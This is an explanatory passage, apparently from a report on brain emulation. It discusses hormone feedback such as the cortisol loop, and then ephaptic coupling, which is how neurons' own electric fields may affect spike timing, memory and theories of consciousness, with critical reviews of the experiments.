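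The blood is a sensible boundary between the emulation and the simulated body. The body model would supply the concentration of each hormone, and the emulation would contain the receptors and their effects. But some hormones are made on both sides of this boundary, so the emulation would have to make them too. *Female hippocampal estrogens have a significant correlation with cyclic fluctuation* (Kato, Hojo and colleagues, 2013) reports that sex steroids reach much higher levels in the male hippocampus than in the blood, because the hippocampus makes its own.

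Signals also travel from the brain to the glands. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, makes the pituitary gland release a hormone called ACTH. ACTH makes the adrenal glands release cortisol, and cortisol then suppresses ACTH. A minimal model of this loop is

dC/dt = b·S·f(C(t − d)) − C / τ

Here C is the cortisol level, S is how strongly the brain drives the system, and f is a function that falls as cortisol rises. d is the delay in the loop, τ is the time constant for clearing cortisol, and b is a constant. If the delay is long enough and f is steep enough, cortisol repeatedly overshoots and undershoots, so the loop can produce pulses even when S is constant.

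Feeding the emulation a recorded cortisol level would remove S from the model. Bad news would no longer raise cortisol, and an emulated person who stayed up all night would still get the usual morning surge. These errors could build up over weeks, since cortisol affects which experiences people remember, and those memories affect how they react later.

Hormones also change each other's effects. In *Unexpected Role of Physiological Estrogen in Acute Stress-Induced Memory Deficits*, female mice with high oestradiol lost dendritic spines and spatial memory after acute stress. An emulation that fixed oestradiol at a low level might miss this effect even if its cortisol responded correctly.

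### Mood, motivation and moment-to-moment thought

People with Addison's disease, whose adrenal glands have failed, get something close to a fixed input of cortisol. They usually take it as tablets on a daily schedule and have to raise the dose themselves when they are ill. Many report fatigue, low mood and poor concentration. But *Ultradian hydrocortisone replacement alters neuronal processing, emotional ambiguity, affect and fatigue* (Russell, Kalafatakis and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which such patients did as well as matched controls on tests of concentration and several kinds of memory.

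Russell and colleagues then compared tablets with a pulsed pump in 21 patients, most with Addison's disease, who spent six weeks on each treatment. The main outcome, recognition of facial expressions, did not differ between treatments, and neither did working memory. Patients reported less mental and physical fatigue with the pump. Their positive mood on the pump was slightly worse on the first day but clearly better by the last week.

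These benefits may not come from the pulses, because the pump also restored the rise in cortisol before waking. In the three people whose blood the team sampled for 24 hours, total cortisol exposure was also 17% to 54% higher with the pump, even though the dose was the same.

Still, the pattern fits the other evidence. An emulation with fixed, normal hormone levels could probably follow a conversation or solve a puzzle about as well as the original brain, but over months its motivation, moods and new memories might differ from the original's. Even an emulation that only has to behave like a typical member of its species over the long term therefore probably needs hormones, because that behavior includes learning. A generic body model might be enough for this. To copy one person, the model would also need that person's daily rhythms and responses to stress, which a brain scan alone would not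 supply.

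## How electric fields couple neighbouring neurons

Neuromodulators and hormones take time to reach a neuron, but a change in an electric field reaches every nearby neuron at almost the same moment. An active neuron changes the voltage in the fluid around it, which slightly changes the voltage across its neighbours' membranes. This effect is called ephaptic coupling. Its physics is simple and nobody seriously disputes it, but researchers disagree about whether the effect is large enough to matter in a healthy brain.

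### The voltage outside a neuron

When channels open at one point on a neuron, positive charge flows into the cell there. The current runs along the inside of the cell, leaves through the membrane elsewhere and returns through the fluid outside. The fluid has electrical resistance, so current flows through it only if there is a voltage difference. The outside voltage is therefore lower where current enters the cell and higher where it leaves.

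For a current I that flows from a single point into uniform tissue, the voltage at a distance r is

V = I / (4πσr)

where σ is the tissue's conductivity, a measure of how easily it carries current. With a conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre, a current of 1 nanoampere produces at 50 micrometres

V = 10⁻⁹ / (4π × 0.3 × 50 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ volts

or about 5 microvolts. *Ephaptic coupling in white matter fibre bundles modulates axonal transmission delays* puts typical outside voltages in the cortex at around 100 microvolts. Reaching that would take about 20 such currents at the same distance, all flowing in the same direction at once.

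In practice it takes more, because the current that enters a neuron also leaves it, and the voltages produced at the two points mostly cancel at a distance. Suppose 1 nanoampere enters a neuron at one point and leaves it 200 micrometres further along. An electrode 1 millimetre from the first point and 1.2 millimetres from the second would pick up −0.27 microvolts from the first and +0.22 from the second, leaving only 0.04. The cancellation can be complete. In the simulations in *Sometimes extracellular recordings fail for good reasons* (2026), cells with the same channels all over their membranes produced no voltage outside the cell.

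Large fields therefore arise only when many neurons that point the same way are active together. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex and hippocampus, lie side by side with their long dendrites parallel, so their currents add up when they receive input together. Researchers record the slow part of this sum as the local field potential.

### How far a field shifts the membrane

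If the outside voltage rises equally all around a neuron, the inside voltage rises with it, and the difference across the membrane stays the same. The neuron responds only if the outside voltage varies along its length. The electric field is how steeply that voltage changes with distance, in millivolts per millimetre. A field drives current into one end of a long neuron and out of the other, which brings one end closer to the firing threshold and the other further from it.

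For a weak, slowly changing field E, the shift at the cell body is roughly

ΔV = λE

where λ is the polarisation length, which depends on the neuron's shape and its angle to the field. Radman (2009), in *Neural Targets of Electric Field Stimulation*, estimated it at 0.11 millimetres for pyramidal cells in the rat hippocampus. *Immediate neurophysiological effects of transcranial electrical stimulation*, a review, gives about 0.2 millimetres for pyramidal cells in the rat hippocampus and cortex.

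According to the same review, the field during the theta rhythm, a strong, slow rhythm of the hippocampus, is about 4 millivolts per millimetre. That would shift the membrane by 0.4 to 0.8 millivolts. A field of 1 millivolt per millimetre would shift it by only 0.1 to 0.2 millivolts, less than the 0.275 millivolts a single synapse contributes in the fly model of Shiu and colleagues. A resting neuron needs a shift of about 15 millivolts to reach its threshold, so natural fields don't make resting neurons fire.

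### Spike timing

A field too weak to cause a spike can still change when the spike occurs. If other input is already raising a neuron's voltage towards a fixed threshold at a rate s, an extra shift ΔV brings the spike forward by

Δt = ΔV / s

Radman and colleagues tested this formula in a 2007 paper. They injected a steadily rising current into neurons in slices of rat hippocampus and compared the firing times with and without a field. With a field of 1 millivolt per millimetre and a voltage rising at 12 millivolts per second, the formula predicts that the firing time will shift by 9 milliseconds. In the four neurons they tested, it shifted by 11 milliseconds on average, with a standard error of 5. At half that field strength, only one neuron in four showed a statistically significant shift.

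At 12 millivolts per second, a neuron takes more than a second to get from rest to threshold. The effect of the same field is much smaller when the voltage rises faster:

| Rise towards threshold | Rate | Change in spike time at 1 mV/mm |
|---|---|---|
| The ramp in the 2007 test | 12 mV/s | 9 ms |
| 10 mV in 100 ms | 100 mV/s | 1.1 ms |
| 15 mV in 75 ms, about half a theta cycle | 200 mV/s | 0.6 ms |

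A slow rise also amplifies noise, because a random fluctuation in the voltage changes the spike time by the same formula. With the 12 millivolts per second ramp, the difference in firing time between a trial with a weak field and one without had a standard deviation of 54 milliseconds, several times the effect of the field. Radman calculated that it would take more than 500 trials per neuron to detect the effect of a 0.5 millivolt per millimetre field in half of all neurons.

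The field is more likely to matter in a large group of neurons, because it pushes similarly oriented neurons the same way. If the noise in each neuron is independent, the average firing time of 100 neurons varies by only 5.4 milliseconds, which is less than the 9-millisecond shift. It is therefore unclear whether an emulation can leave out fields under Sandberg and Bostrom's rule, which allows it to omit any effect hidden by the brain's noise.

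*The Effect of Spatially Inhomogeneous Extracellular Electric Fields on Neurons* (Anastassiou et al., 2010) simulated neurons with realistic shapes in the uneven electric fields of the hippocampus. The fields from the theta rhythm and sharp waves, which are brief bursts of synchronized activity, could change spike times considerably.

### Single neurons in rat cortex

In 2011 Anastassiou and colleagues tested the effect in living slices of cortex from young rats. They used drugs to stop the neurons from signalling through synapses, and placed up to 12 fine electrodes in and around the cells. One electrode, 50 to 150 micrometres from a neuron, delivered a weak alternating current.

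A field of about 3 millivolts per millimetre made the membrane voltage swing by about 0.16 millivolts. That is half of what Radman's polarisation length predicts, perhaps because this field weakened quickly with distance. The team then injected a steady current into 25 neurons to make them fire two to four times a second. The field did not noticeably change the number of spikes, but it shifted them towards a particular phase of its cycle. At one cycle per second, 0.74 millivolts per millimetre was enough to have a detectable effect, while at 30 cycles per second it took about 5.6, which is around the top of the natural range. When the team recorded four neighbouring neurons at once, a slow field also shifted their spikes towards a shared phase.

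Most spikes were still spread around the cycle, although Anastassiou and colleagues call the effect strong. On a scale from 0 (no preferred phase) to 1 (every spike at the same phase), phase locking in the single neurons was 0.05 at the weakest field and 0.15 at the strongest, which was nearly 6 millivolts per millimetre.

The experimental conditions also made it easier for the field to affect the neurons. The steady current kept each neuron close to its threshold, and the drugs had removed the synaptic input that makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate in a living brain. *Immediate neurophysiological effects of transcranial electrical stimulation* points out that the voltage shifts were about as large as a neuron's internal noise, 0.2 to 0.4 millivolts, and much smaller than the usual synaptic background. Because the field came from an electrode, the experiment shows what a field of natural strength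 can do, but not that neurons produce such a field in the right place at the right time.

### Feedback in ferret cortex

Fröhlich and McCormick (2010), in *Endogenous electric fields may guide neocortical network activity*, studied a whole network with its synapses still working. They used slices of ferret visual cortex, which spontaneously alternate between active and silent phases, as the cortex does in deep sleep.

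Constant fields of 0.5 to 4 millivolts per millimetre sped up the rhythm by shortening its silent phases, according to the review *Effects of weak transcranial alternating current stimulation on brain activity*. An alternating field with a frequency close to the slice's own made the rhythm more regular. *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain* puts the threshold in these experiments at 0.5 millivolts per millimetre, which is within the natural range.

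A network can be more sensitive to an electric field than a single neuron because its synapses spread the effect. Near the end of a silent phase, a small voltage shift may make a few neurons fire slightly early, and they then excite others. In Fröhlich and McCormick's computer model, a weak shift that reached many connected neurons at once was enough to reproduce what they saw in the slices.

*Rational design of transcranial current stimulation (TCS)* also reports an experiment resembling a replay test, in which applying irregular fields that earlier experimenters had recorded in living animals greatly enhanced the slices' rhythm.

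In the most informative experiment, a computer measured the slice's activity and used the measurements to control the applied field in real time. A field in the same direction as the natural one made the activity more synchronous, and a field in the opposite direction made it less synchronous. Ole Paulsen, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not involved, told Scientific American's *Cortical Call Out* that the drop in synchrony shows that the tissue's own field helps to synchronise its activity.

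That conclusion is not secure, because the opposing field may not have exactly cancelled the slice's own. The opposing field was about as strong as the field in an intact ferret brain, and a thin slice probably produces a weaker one. Any excess could have disrupted the rhythm even if the slice's own field had no effect. The opposing field was also uniform, unlike a natural one.

### Waves that cross a cut

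If electric fields can carry activity by themselves, activity should be able to spread between pieces of tissue with no working connection. Chiang, Shivacharan and colleagues (2019), in *Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice can self-propagate non-synaptically*, studied slow waves that travelled through slices of hippocampus at about 0.1 metres per second. The waves continued when the team blocked synapses and gap junctions. They also crossed a complete cut through the slice, as long as the two pieces lay close together.

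A field spreads almost instantly, so the speed of the wave must depend on how long each group of neurons takes to respond. *New form of neural communication at a distance* (Bownds, 2019) quotes a commentary by Dickson that attributes the response to calcium spikes in the dendrites. These spikes produce a field that triggers the same response in neighbouring neurons.

A diffusing chemical could also cross a cut, but it would be far too slow to keep up with the wave. At 0.1 metres per second, the wave covers 100 micrometres in a millisecond. Even potassium, which diffuses faster than dopamine, would take about 2 seconds to travel that far.

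Chiang and colleagues could also weaken or block the wave by applying local fields of natural strength. This result and the cut experiment are good evidence that the wave travels by ephaptic coupling.

Other scientists were sceptical at first. The journal's reviewers demanded more experiments before they accepted the paper, according to Technology Networks' *Discovering a New Form of Communication in the Brain*. The laboratory reports in Physiology News that it has kept trying to disprove its own explanation, without success.

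A more lasting objection is that the hippocampus may be a special case because its neurons are so neatly layered. The review *Fields or firings?* notes that Chiang and colleagues raised this themselves. Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues, working in a different laboratory, partly answered it in *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex* (2021). They found that pieces of cortex with no synaptic connection still influenced each other's slow rhythm, but only if their layers lined up. The physics predicts this because the field of a row of parallel neurons has a direction, whereas the effect of a chemical leaking across the gap should depend much less on alignment.

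Faster activity can also cross a cut. In *Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction*, a laser set off waves of 5 to 50 cycles per second at one end of each of six hippocampal slices. The waves crossed a complete cut through the tissue, travelling at 0.10 to 0.13 metres per second.

None of these experiments shows that fields matter much when synapses are working. Synapses can also carry a slow wave, so a brain with both routes might behave almost the same without the fields. Testing this in a living brain would mean cancelling the fields while leaving the synapses alone, which is much harder than cutting a slice. (A study that MIT announced in July 2026 argues that fields steer neurons during a memory task, but it relies on statistical analysis of recordings.)

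### Tightly packed axons

The point-source formula suggests two ways for a single cell to have a large effect. It can be very close to its neighbour, or something can stop its current from spreading. At 2 micrometres instead of 50, a current of 1 nanoampere produces 133 microvolts. If the surroundings also conduct only a third as well, it produces 400. (The formula assumes uniform tissue, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

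Experiments in the 1940s demonstrated electric-field coupling between parallel axons. When the fluid around the axons conducted poorly, spikes that started at slightly different times synchronised and slowed each other down.

*Regular afferent activity and structural homogeneity gate ephaptic synchronization* (2026) simulated a bundle of 100 axons in the dorsal column, a tract that carries touch signals up the spinal cord. Removing the ephaptic term from the equations made the axons fire less synchronously, but the intervals between each axon's spikes remained largely similar. Because the term was removed only in a model, the result doesn't show how large the effect is in a real spinal cord.

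### Purkinje cells

Purkinje cells are the large inhibitory neurons that carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, a region important for movement. Smaller neurons called basket cells inhibit them through ordinary synapses. Many basket cells also wrap the tips of their axons around the start of the Purkinje cell's axon, where its spikes begin. This brush-like wrapping, the pinceau, contains few synapses, so anatomists long wondered what it was for. It seems to inhibit the Purkinje cell electrically, in these steps:

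1. A spike travels down the basket cell's axon towards the pinceau.
2. Current flows out of the axon's tips into the narrow space around the Purkinje cell's axon.
3. The pinceau keeps the current from spreading, so the outside voltage rises there.
4. The inside of the Purkinje cell hardly changes, because it connects to the rest of a large cell. The difference between inside and outside therefore moves away from the threshold.

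This inhibition is almost immediate because no transmitter has to cross a gap. According to the modelling study *Annihilation of action potentials induces electrical coupling between neurons* (2025), about 200 microvolts outside a Purkinje cell is enough to change its firing rate. The model also predicts that a slight excitation can follow about half a millisecond after the inhibition begins.

*Basket to Purkinje Cell Inhibitory Ephaptic Coupling Is Abolished in Episodic Ataxia* (2023) tested the effect by activating basket cells with light while a drug blocked their synapses. Purkinje cells with a pinceau briefly fired about 15% less, a smaller effect than earlier work had found. Those without a pinceau showed no such inhibition. The electrical inhibition was missing in episodic ataxia type 1, an inherited disorder that causes attacks of unsteady movement. This doesn't prove that its loss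 causes the attacks, because the disorder could also disturb other signals.

Fish have a similar arrangement around the Mauthner cell, a large neuron that triggers escape. A cap of poorly conducting tissue surrounds the place where the cell's spikes begin. *Inhibition among olfactory receptor neurons* describes how inhibitory neurons end inside this cap and raise the voltage just outside the cell.

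Purkinje cells also affect each other, but their field tends to make them fire together. Jæger and Tveito (2026), in *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, simulated two neighbouring Purkinje cells with no synapse or gap junction between them. They calculated the cells' activity and the voltage outside them together, so that the voltage could act back on the cells. Most models calculate the activity first and then use it to work out the voltage. The two cells gradually synchronised, at a speed that depended on the distance between them and the conductivity of the fluid around them.

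Pyramidal cells in the same study also changed the timing of a neighbour's spikes. But one neuron could make another fire only when Jæger and Tveito reduced the conductivity far below normal, so they consider changes in timing much more plausible than direct triggering. The synchronisation of Purkinje cells also depends on where their sodium channels are. In *Sometimes extracellular recordings fail for good reasons*, two model cells synchronised when the channels clustered at the start of the axon, as they do in real cells, but not when they were spread evenly.

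*Coordination of spike timing among the neurons of the cerebellum* (2026) examined hundreds of neurons in the cerebellum of behaving animals during quick eye movements. As neighbouring cells of the same type fired faster, spikes within a millisecond of each other became increasingly common compared with chance, while spikes 2 to 4 milliseconds apart did not. This pattern is consistent with coupling by electric fields. But shared input and, in some types of cerebellar neuron, gap junctions can also make cells fire together, so the timing alone can't show how much the field contributes.

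### Paired smell receptors in flies

The clearest case is in the fruit fly's antenna, where smell-sensing neurons sit in tiny hairs, usually two to a hair, with no synapses between them. The neurons in each hair share a small amount of fluid with a high electrical resistance. The fluid's voltage drives current into both neurons, so when an odour opens channels in one, the voltage drops and less current enters the other. Each neuron can therefore inhibit its neighbour.

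Zhang, Tsang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Asymmetric ephaptic inhibition between compartmentalized olfactory receptor neurons* that an electrical connection is enough to produce this inhibition. They pushed a tungsten electrode through two neighbouring hairs to join them electrically. Vinegar kept neurons in the first hair firing. When a second odour excited a neuron in the other hair, the neurons in the first fired less. After the team withdrew the electrode from the second hair, the second odour no longer affected the neurons in the first. Nobody has been able to connect and disconnect neurons in the cortex this cleanly.

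The larger neuron usually inhibits the smaller one more strongly than the reverse, because it has more effect on the voltage they share. In one type of hair, the larger neuron could change this voltage by about 23 millivolts and the smaller one by about 10. These changes are at least 100 times as large as typical voltages outside neurons in the cortex. In most pairs the team tested with light, the smaller neuron also changed its firing rate more for a given change in voltage, which makes it easier to inhibit.

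*Olfactory receptor neurons are sensitive to stimulus onset asynchrony* (2024) confirmed that the paired neurons inhibit each other, though less strongly than in the first report, probably because the earlier experiments used a much higher concentration of the inhibiting odour. It also found signs that the inhibition is greater when two odours fluctuate together. This might help a fly tell whether they come from the same source, since odours from one source tend to arrive together.

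A map of the synapses in the fly's brain can't show this interaction, because it happens in the antenna before the signal reaches the brain. But a modeller who knew which neurons share a hair could add it fairly easily, as an inhibitory connection that is stronger from the larger neuron to the smaller one. The modeller could give basket cells a similar connection with almost no delay. The fields in the cortex are harder to replace with fixed connections, because they depend on the positions, orientations and current activity of thousands of neurons.

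## Whether the brain's own fields affect cognition

Electric fields as strong as the brain's own can shift the timing of spikes in brain slices. To show that cognition depends on these fields, an experimenter would have to change them without changing the synaptic input, and find that the animal's memory or behaviour also changes.

Testing whether the brain's own fields affect cognition is difficult because the synaptic input that drives neurons also creates the field. Like blood oxygen, the field will therefore correlate with what the animal sees or remembers even if no neuron responds to it.

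### Monkeys remembering a location

The best-known case that the brain's own fields affect cognition comes from Dimitris Pinotsis of City St George's, University of London, and Earl Miller of MIT, who reanalysed recordings from two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw a target at one of six positions around a circle, remembered the position for 0.75 seconds and then looked at it. 32-electrode grids, each 2 millimetres across, recorded the local field potential in the frontal eye fields and the supplementary eye fields, two areas that help to control eye movements.

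The analysis did not use the spikes of individual neurons. Pinotsis and Miller estimated both the neural activity and the electric field from the local field potentials:

1. They fitted a model in which the activity at each electrode decays over time and depends on the activity at the others. It accounted for about 40% of the variance in the recordings.
2. They treated the parallel dendrites near the electrodes as one long cylinder in a conducting fluid, and calculated the voltage outside it from the modelled activity.
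3. They took the slope of that voltage as the field.

Pinotsis and Miller (2022), in *Beyond dimension reduction*, then measured how consistent the field and the activity were across trials with the same remembered location. At one electrode, the field correlated significantly between trials in 81% of comparisons, and the activity in 77%. Depending on the location, the field was significantly more consistent than the activity at 11% to 27% of the electrodes, so most electrodes showed no clear difference. The main comparison used only the 25% to 40% of trials on which the model agreed with another method of grouping the electrodes.

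The neurons that hold a memory change from trial to trial, a process neuroscientists call representational drift. Pinotsis and Miller suggest that a stable electric field acts as "guard rails" that keep the changing neurons on course. MIT News reported that the fields were more stable than the activity of individual neurons, but the study compared them only with modelled activity averaged over the neurons near each electrode.

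### Stability from averaging

A field sums the currents of many cells, and sums are usually more stable than their parts. Suppose that every neuron's activity during a trial consists of a shared pattern with a variance of 1 and noise of its own with a variance of 4, which is different on every trial. For an average over n neurons, the correlation between two trials is

r = 1 / (1 + 4/n)

This gives 0.2 for one neuron and 0.96 for the average of 100. The average is stable even though it has no effect on any of the neurons. In the 2022 study, the activity at each electrode was already an average, and the calculated field combined several of these averages. The extra averaging could easily explain a rise from 77% to 81%.

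The brain can also benefit from a stable average without using a field, because a neuron with thousands of synapses already adds up its inputs. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* describes theoretical work in which individual neurons drift only in ways that preserve the population's overall signal to other neurons. According to the review *Memory engram stability and flexibility*, some experiments have found that simple patterns across a population persist while the individual neurons change.

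Pinotsis and Miller make two arguments that bear on this objection. First, many different arrangements of currents produce the same field, so the neurons can change while the field stays the same. But this is also true of any average, and it doesn't show that the brain keeps the field constant. Second, they could identify the remembered location from differences between the raw voltages on separate trials, without using either of their models. This makes it less likely that the models created the result, but it doesn't rule out averaging, because each electrode already records a sum over many cells.

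They also found that the field predicted the remembered location better than the modelled activity did. But for this comparison they calculated the field directly from the recordings, which contain the 60% of the variance that the modelled activity lacks. They also tested one electrode at a time, and the calculated field at each electrode includes signals from its neighbours.

### The causality analysis

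A stable field might still be a by-product, so the next question was whether it acts on the neurons. Pinotsis and Miller (2023), in *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation*, first added the field's effect to their model of neural activity:

dV/dt = −V/τ + K∗f(V + Vₑ) + U

Here V is the average membrane voltage, τ is its time constant and Vₑ is the voltage outside the cells. K describes the connections, f converts voltage into firing, and U is random input. The original model is the same but without Vₑ.

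Adding Vₑ improved the fit for four of the six locations in the frontal eye fields and for fewer in the supplementary eye fields. Where it didn't help, the model predicted that the field would change neural activity by as much as 200% in the first area and 600% in the second. Pinotsis and Miller think the model overfits when fluctuations are large. The improved fits may not be due to the field either. The model calculates Vₑ from V, so the new term is another way for activity in one place to affect activity elsewhere, and synapses that the model leaves out could have the same effect.

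Pinotsis and Miller's main evidence comes from Granger causality, a statistical method that normally tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict the future of another. A field acts almost instantly, so they replaced time with space. For each moment, they moved along the electrodes from an arbitrarily chosen end and tested whether the field at the positions already covered helped to predict the activity at the next one. The score from field to activity was between 6.4 and 8.2, while the score from activity to field never exceeded 0.08. They concluded that the field drives the neurons.

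That doesn't follow, because a field can predict the next activity without affecting it. Suppose that the field at each position is the average of the activity there and at the two neighbouring positions. If three positions in a row have activities of 4, 1 and 7, the field in the middle is 4. Anyone who knows that field and the first two activities can work out the third exactly:

3 × 4 − 4 − 1 = 7

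The formula in the study is more complicated, but it also mixes activity from different positions.

The choice of model makes the result harder still to interpret. To avoid assuming what they wanted to prove, Pinotsis and Miller took the activity from the model without Vₑ and calculated the field from it. In these equations, activity produces the field but the field doesn't affect activity, yet the analysis yielded a strong effect of the field on activity. A real effect could have influenced the recordings used to fit the model, but this analysis can't separate it from the effect of the formula.

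In the 2023 paper, Pinotsis and Miller also make a theoretical argument based on synergetics, a theory of complex systems in which slow variables control fast ones, as temperature determines whether water molecules form ice. They treat the field as the slow variable, partly because physicists describe the brain's fields as quasi-static. But in physics, "quasi-static" means that a field follows its currents with negligible delay, so the field can't lag behind the currents and control them in this way. Pinotsis and Miller acknowledge that other slow processes, such as changes in synapses, might explain the stability they found.

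*A historical review of ephaptic field research* (2026) nevertheless treats the 2023 paper as direct evidence that fields have a causal role in forming memory networks. The paper's recordings are reasonable evidence that local field potentials carry information about a remembered location, but very weak evidence that neurons use the field. Another study by Pinotsis and Miller, which MIT News announced in July 2026, attributes variability in neural activity to ephaptic effects, but it is also an analysis of recordings.

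### Cytoelectric coupling

Pinotsis, Fridman and Miller (2023), in *Cytoelectric coupling*, also propose that the brain's fields change neurons' internal structure by acting on the cytoskeleton, the protein scaffold that gives a cell its shape. They suggest that fields could do this by moving charged molecules (electrodiffusion) or by producing mechanical forces that the cell converts into chemical signals (mechanotransduction). According to City, University of London (2023), these changes might tune the brain to process information efficiently and so make thinking more flexible.

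Findings from other research support the proposal, but it remains a hypothesis, and a direct effect on single molecules looks doubtful. A field of 1 millivolt per millimetre changes the energy of a molecule with one unit of charge by a millionth of an electronvolt for every micrometre it moves along the field. Random thermal motion at body temperature has a typical energy of about 0.027 electronvolts, some 27,000 times as much. Even a molecule with 100 charges would gain only a small fraction of its thermal energy over that distance. Larger structures, or ion channels that amplify small voltage changes, might respond more strongly.

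If the hypothesis is correct, an emulation would need to reproduce the field's immediate effect on spikes and also include a slow variable that depends on past fields and changes the neurons' properties.

### Weak currents through the scalp

Researchers can change the field in a human brain by passing a weak steady or alternating current between electrodes on the scalp. *Differential polarization of cortical pyramidal neuron dendrites through weak extracellular fields* puts these fields at up to 2 millivolts per millimetre, comparable to natural ones. In 2017, Huang and colleagues measured them in ten epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. A current of 2 milliamperes, typical of such studies, produced at most about 0.8 millivolts per millimetre in the cortex. That would shift a neuron's membrane voltage by only about 0.08 millivolts.

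Fields this weak can still affect spikes in a working brain. In 2019, Krause and colleagues recorded single neurons in awake monkeys and found that alternating current applied to the scalp changed when neurons fired, but not how often. The current also stimulates nerves in the skin, which could have changed the timing indirectly. Vieira and colleagues tested this in 2020 by numbing the monkeys' scalps, and the neurons still fired in time with the current.

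Stimulation of nerves in the skin remains a serious problem for experiments in people. Asamoah and colleagues showed in 2019 that it could account for effects of alternating current on the motor system, including effects on tremor, and that numbing the skin weakened these effects. Without a comparable control, researchers can't tell whether a change in behaviour came from a field in the brain.

A 2015 review by Horvath and colleagues found that a single session of direct current had no reliable effect on cognition in healthy people. In 2023, Grover and colleagues combined more than 100 studies of alternating current and found modest to moderate improvements in cognition. But studies with positive results are more likely to be published, and averaging the studies doesn't remove a problem that many of them share, such as stimulation of the skin.

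Even a reliable improvement from an applied field would show only that the brain is sensitive to fields, not that it normally uses them. An applied field is also nearly uniform across a neuron and has a rhythm set by a machine, whereas a natural field is uneven and arises from the synaptic currents already driving the neurons.

Another monkey study suggests that this difference matters. Krause and colleagues reported in 2022 that when neurons were already firing in time with a natural rhythm, the applied current often made them follow that rhythm less closely, because the two competed. The monkey experiments are therefore strong evidence that weak fields can shift spikes in an intact brain, but only indirect evidence that natural fields do so usefully.

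### Cancelling the natural field

A more direct experiment would remove the natural field while an animal is using its memory. It might work as follows:

1. Electrodes record the voltage at many points in a region that the task requires.
2. A computer calculates the field and, within about a millisecond, applies one of equal strength in the opposite direction.
3. Separate electrodes check that the field around the neurons has nearly disappeared, and that their synaptic input was unchanged when the cancellation began.
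4. On other trials, the computer applies a cancelling signal recorded earlier, which has the same strength but the wrong timing.

The fourth step controls for side effects of the current. If neurons use the field, accurate cancellation should impair memory even though it exposes the neurons to less electrical disturbance than the mistimed signal does. If the field is a by-product, accurate cancellation should do no harm and might help slightly by removing a source of noise. Later changes in synaptic input would not invalidate the test, because a field that shifts spikes will also change the input to the next neurons.

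The experiment would be technically difficult. Natural fields vary over distances much smaller than a millimetre, while a few stimulating electrodes can produce only a smooth pattern. The applied current also interferes with the recording that controls it. According to Jæger and Tveito, ephaptic effects should be strongest in very narrow spaces between cells, where voltage is hard to measure directly. They give this as one reason the debate has lasted so long and so much of the evidence comes from models.

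Nobody appears to have cancelled the brain's natural field in a behaving animal. The closest precedent is Fröhlich and McCormick's experiment on slices of ferret cortex. They applied an opposing field, which reduced synchrony but may have been stronger than the slice's own field. In 2012, Berényi and colleagues used a related method in freely moving rats. Their equipment detected the start of a seizure and responded with electrical pulses through the skull, which shortened the seizures. The pulses disrupted an abnormal rhythm, so the experiment doesn't show what the ordinary field does.

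The hippocampus would be a good place to start, because its neat layers and fairly regular theta rhythm should make its field easier to cancel. A rat could learn a route and then try to recall it while the theta field is cancelled. If its memory remained normal, fields would seem much less likely to play a large role in the less orderly cortex.

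## Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness

If cancelling the theta field made a rat forget its route, the field would be a working part of memory, much as a synapse is. Some theorists make the stronger claim that conscious experience is the brain's electromagnetic field, or some part or pattern of it. On this view, seeing red is a certain configuration of the field, and neurons matter only because they produce it.

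Johnjoe McFadden, a geneticist at the University of Surrey, and Susan Pockett, a neuroscientist at the University of Auckland, independently published versions of this idea in 2000. McFadden thinks the conscious field guides voluntary action, while Pockett came to think it does not.

### McFadden's argument

McFadden calls his theory the conscious electromagnetic information theory, or cemi. McFadden (2002), in *Synchronous Firing and Its Influence on the Brain’s Electromagnetic Field*, presented it as an answer to the binding problem, the puzzle of how a brain that handles colour, shape and movement in different places produces a single experience. With the additions that McFadden (2020) made in *Integrating information in the brain’s EM field*, the argument runs as follows:

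1. Conscious experience is unified. Someone who looks at an apple sees its colour and shape together.
2. The neurons that respond to the colour and the shape are separate cells, and none of them carries the whole scene.
3. Signals between neurons bring information together only over time. When the last neuron in a chain fires, the first may already be responding to something else, so no physical state contains all the information at once.
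4. The electromagnetic field combines information in space, at a single moment, because its strength at any point depends on all the charges around it. Neurons that fire in synchrony reinforce each other's fields, while the fields of neurons that fire at random mostly cancel.
5. The field is therefore the only thing in the brain that could be a unified experience.
6. The field also acts back on neurons that are close to firing. Consciousness is the part of the field whose information reaches motor neurons in this way, either directly or through memories that the person later reports. People experience this influence as free will.

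Neurons are anatomically separate, and nobody disputes that their fields add up. Whether the field influences neurons in a healthy brain is also an empirical question, and it is still partly open. The evidence that experience is unified comes from introspection. The claims that signals between neurons can't produce this unity, and that the field must therefore be the experience, are philosophical, and no recording alone could confirm them.

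McFadden's main evidence is that synchronised firing tends to accompany awareness. *The CEMI Field Theory* (McFadden, 2013) describes an experiment by Wilke and colleagues in which monkeys pulled a lever when a red dot disappeared. Surrounding dots sometimes kept them from noticing. Neurons in the first two visual areas of the cortex fired at the same rate whether or not the monkey noticed, but the local field potential differed at about 9 to 30 cycles per second.

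McFadden sees no obvious reason why synchrony should matter if neurons alone produce consciousness, since the same spikes would carry the same information whenever they arrived. But neurons are sensitive to timing even without field effects, because inputs that arrive together are more likely to make them fire. The local field potential largely reflects synaptic input, so it could track what the monkey noticed even if the field itself had no effect.

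### Whether a field joins information

McFadden contrasts the field with an AND gate, a computer component that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. A single output bit can't preserve both inputs, so he denies that the gate physically integrates them.

The field at a single point has the same limitation. If two groups of neurons contribute 3 and 1 units to its strength, the total is 4, the same as if they contributed 2 each. Separating the contributions takes measurements at many points, and something then has to compare those measurements, which brings back the binding problem. McFadden points out that a phone can pick up a whole film from a Wi-Fi signal anywhere in a room. But the phone does this by following the signal as it changes, so it too puts the film together over time.

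He also describes an AND gate made from a field, with two transmitters and a receiver that responds only when both are on. The signals add up in the field to 0, 1 or 2, and the receiver applies a threshold of, say, 1.5, without which the system would not compute AND. A neuron with two synapses does the same thing when it adds up its inputs and fires only above a certain voltage.

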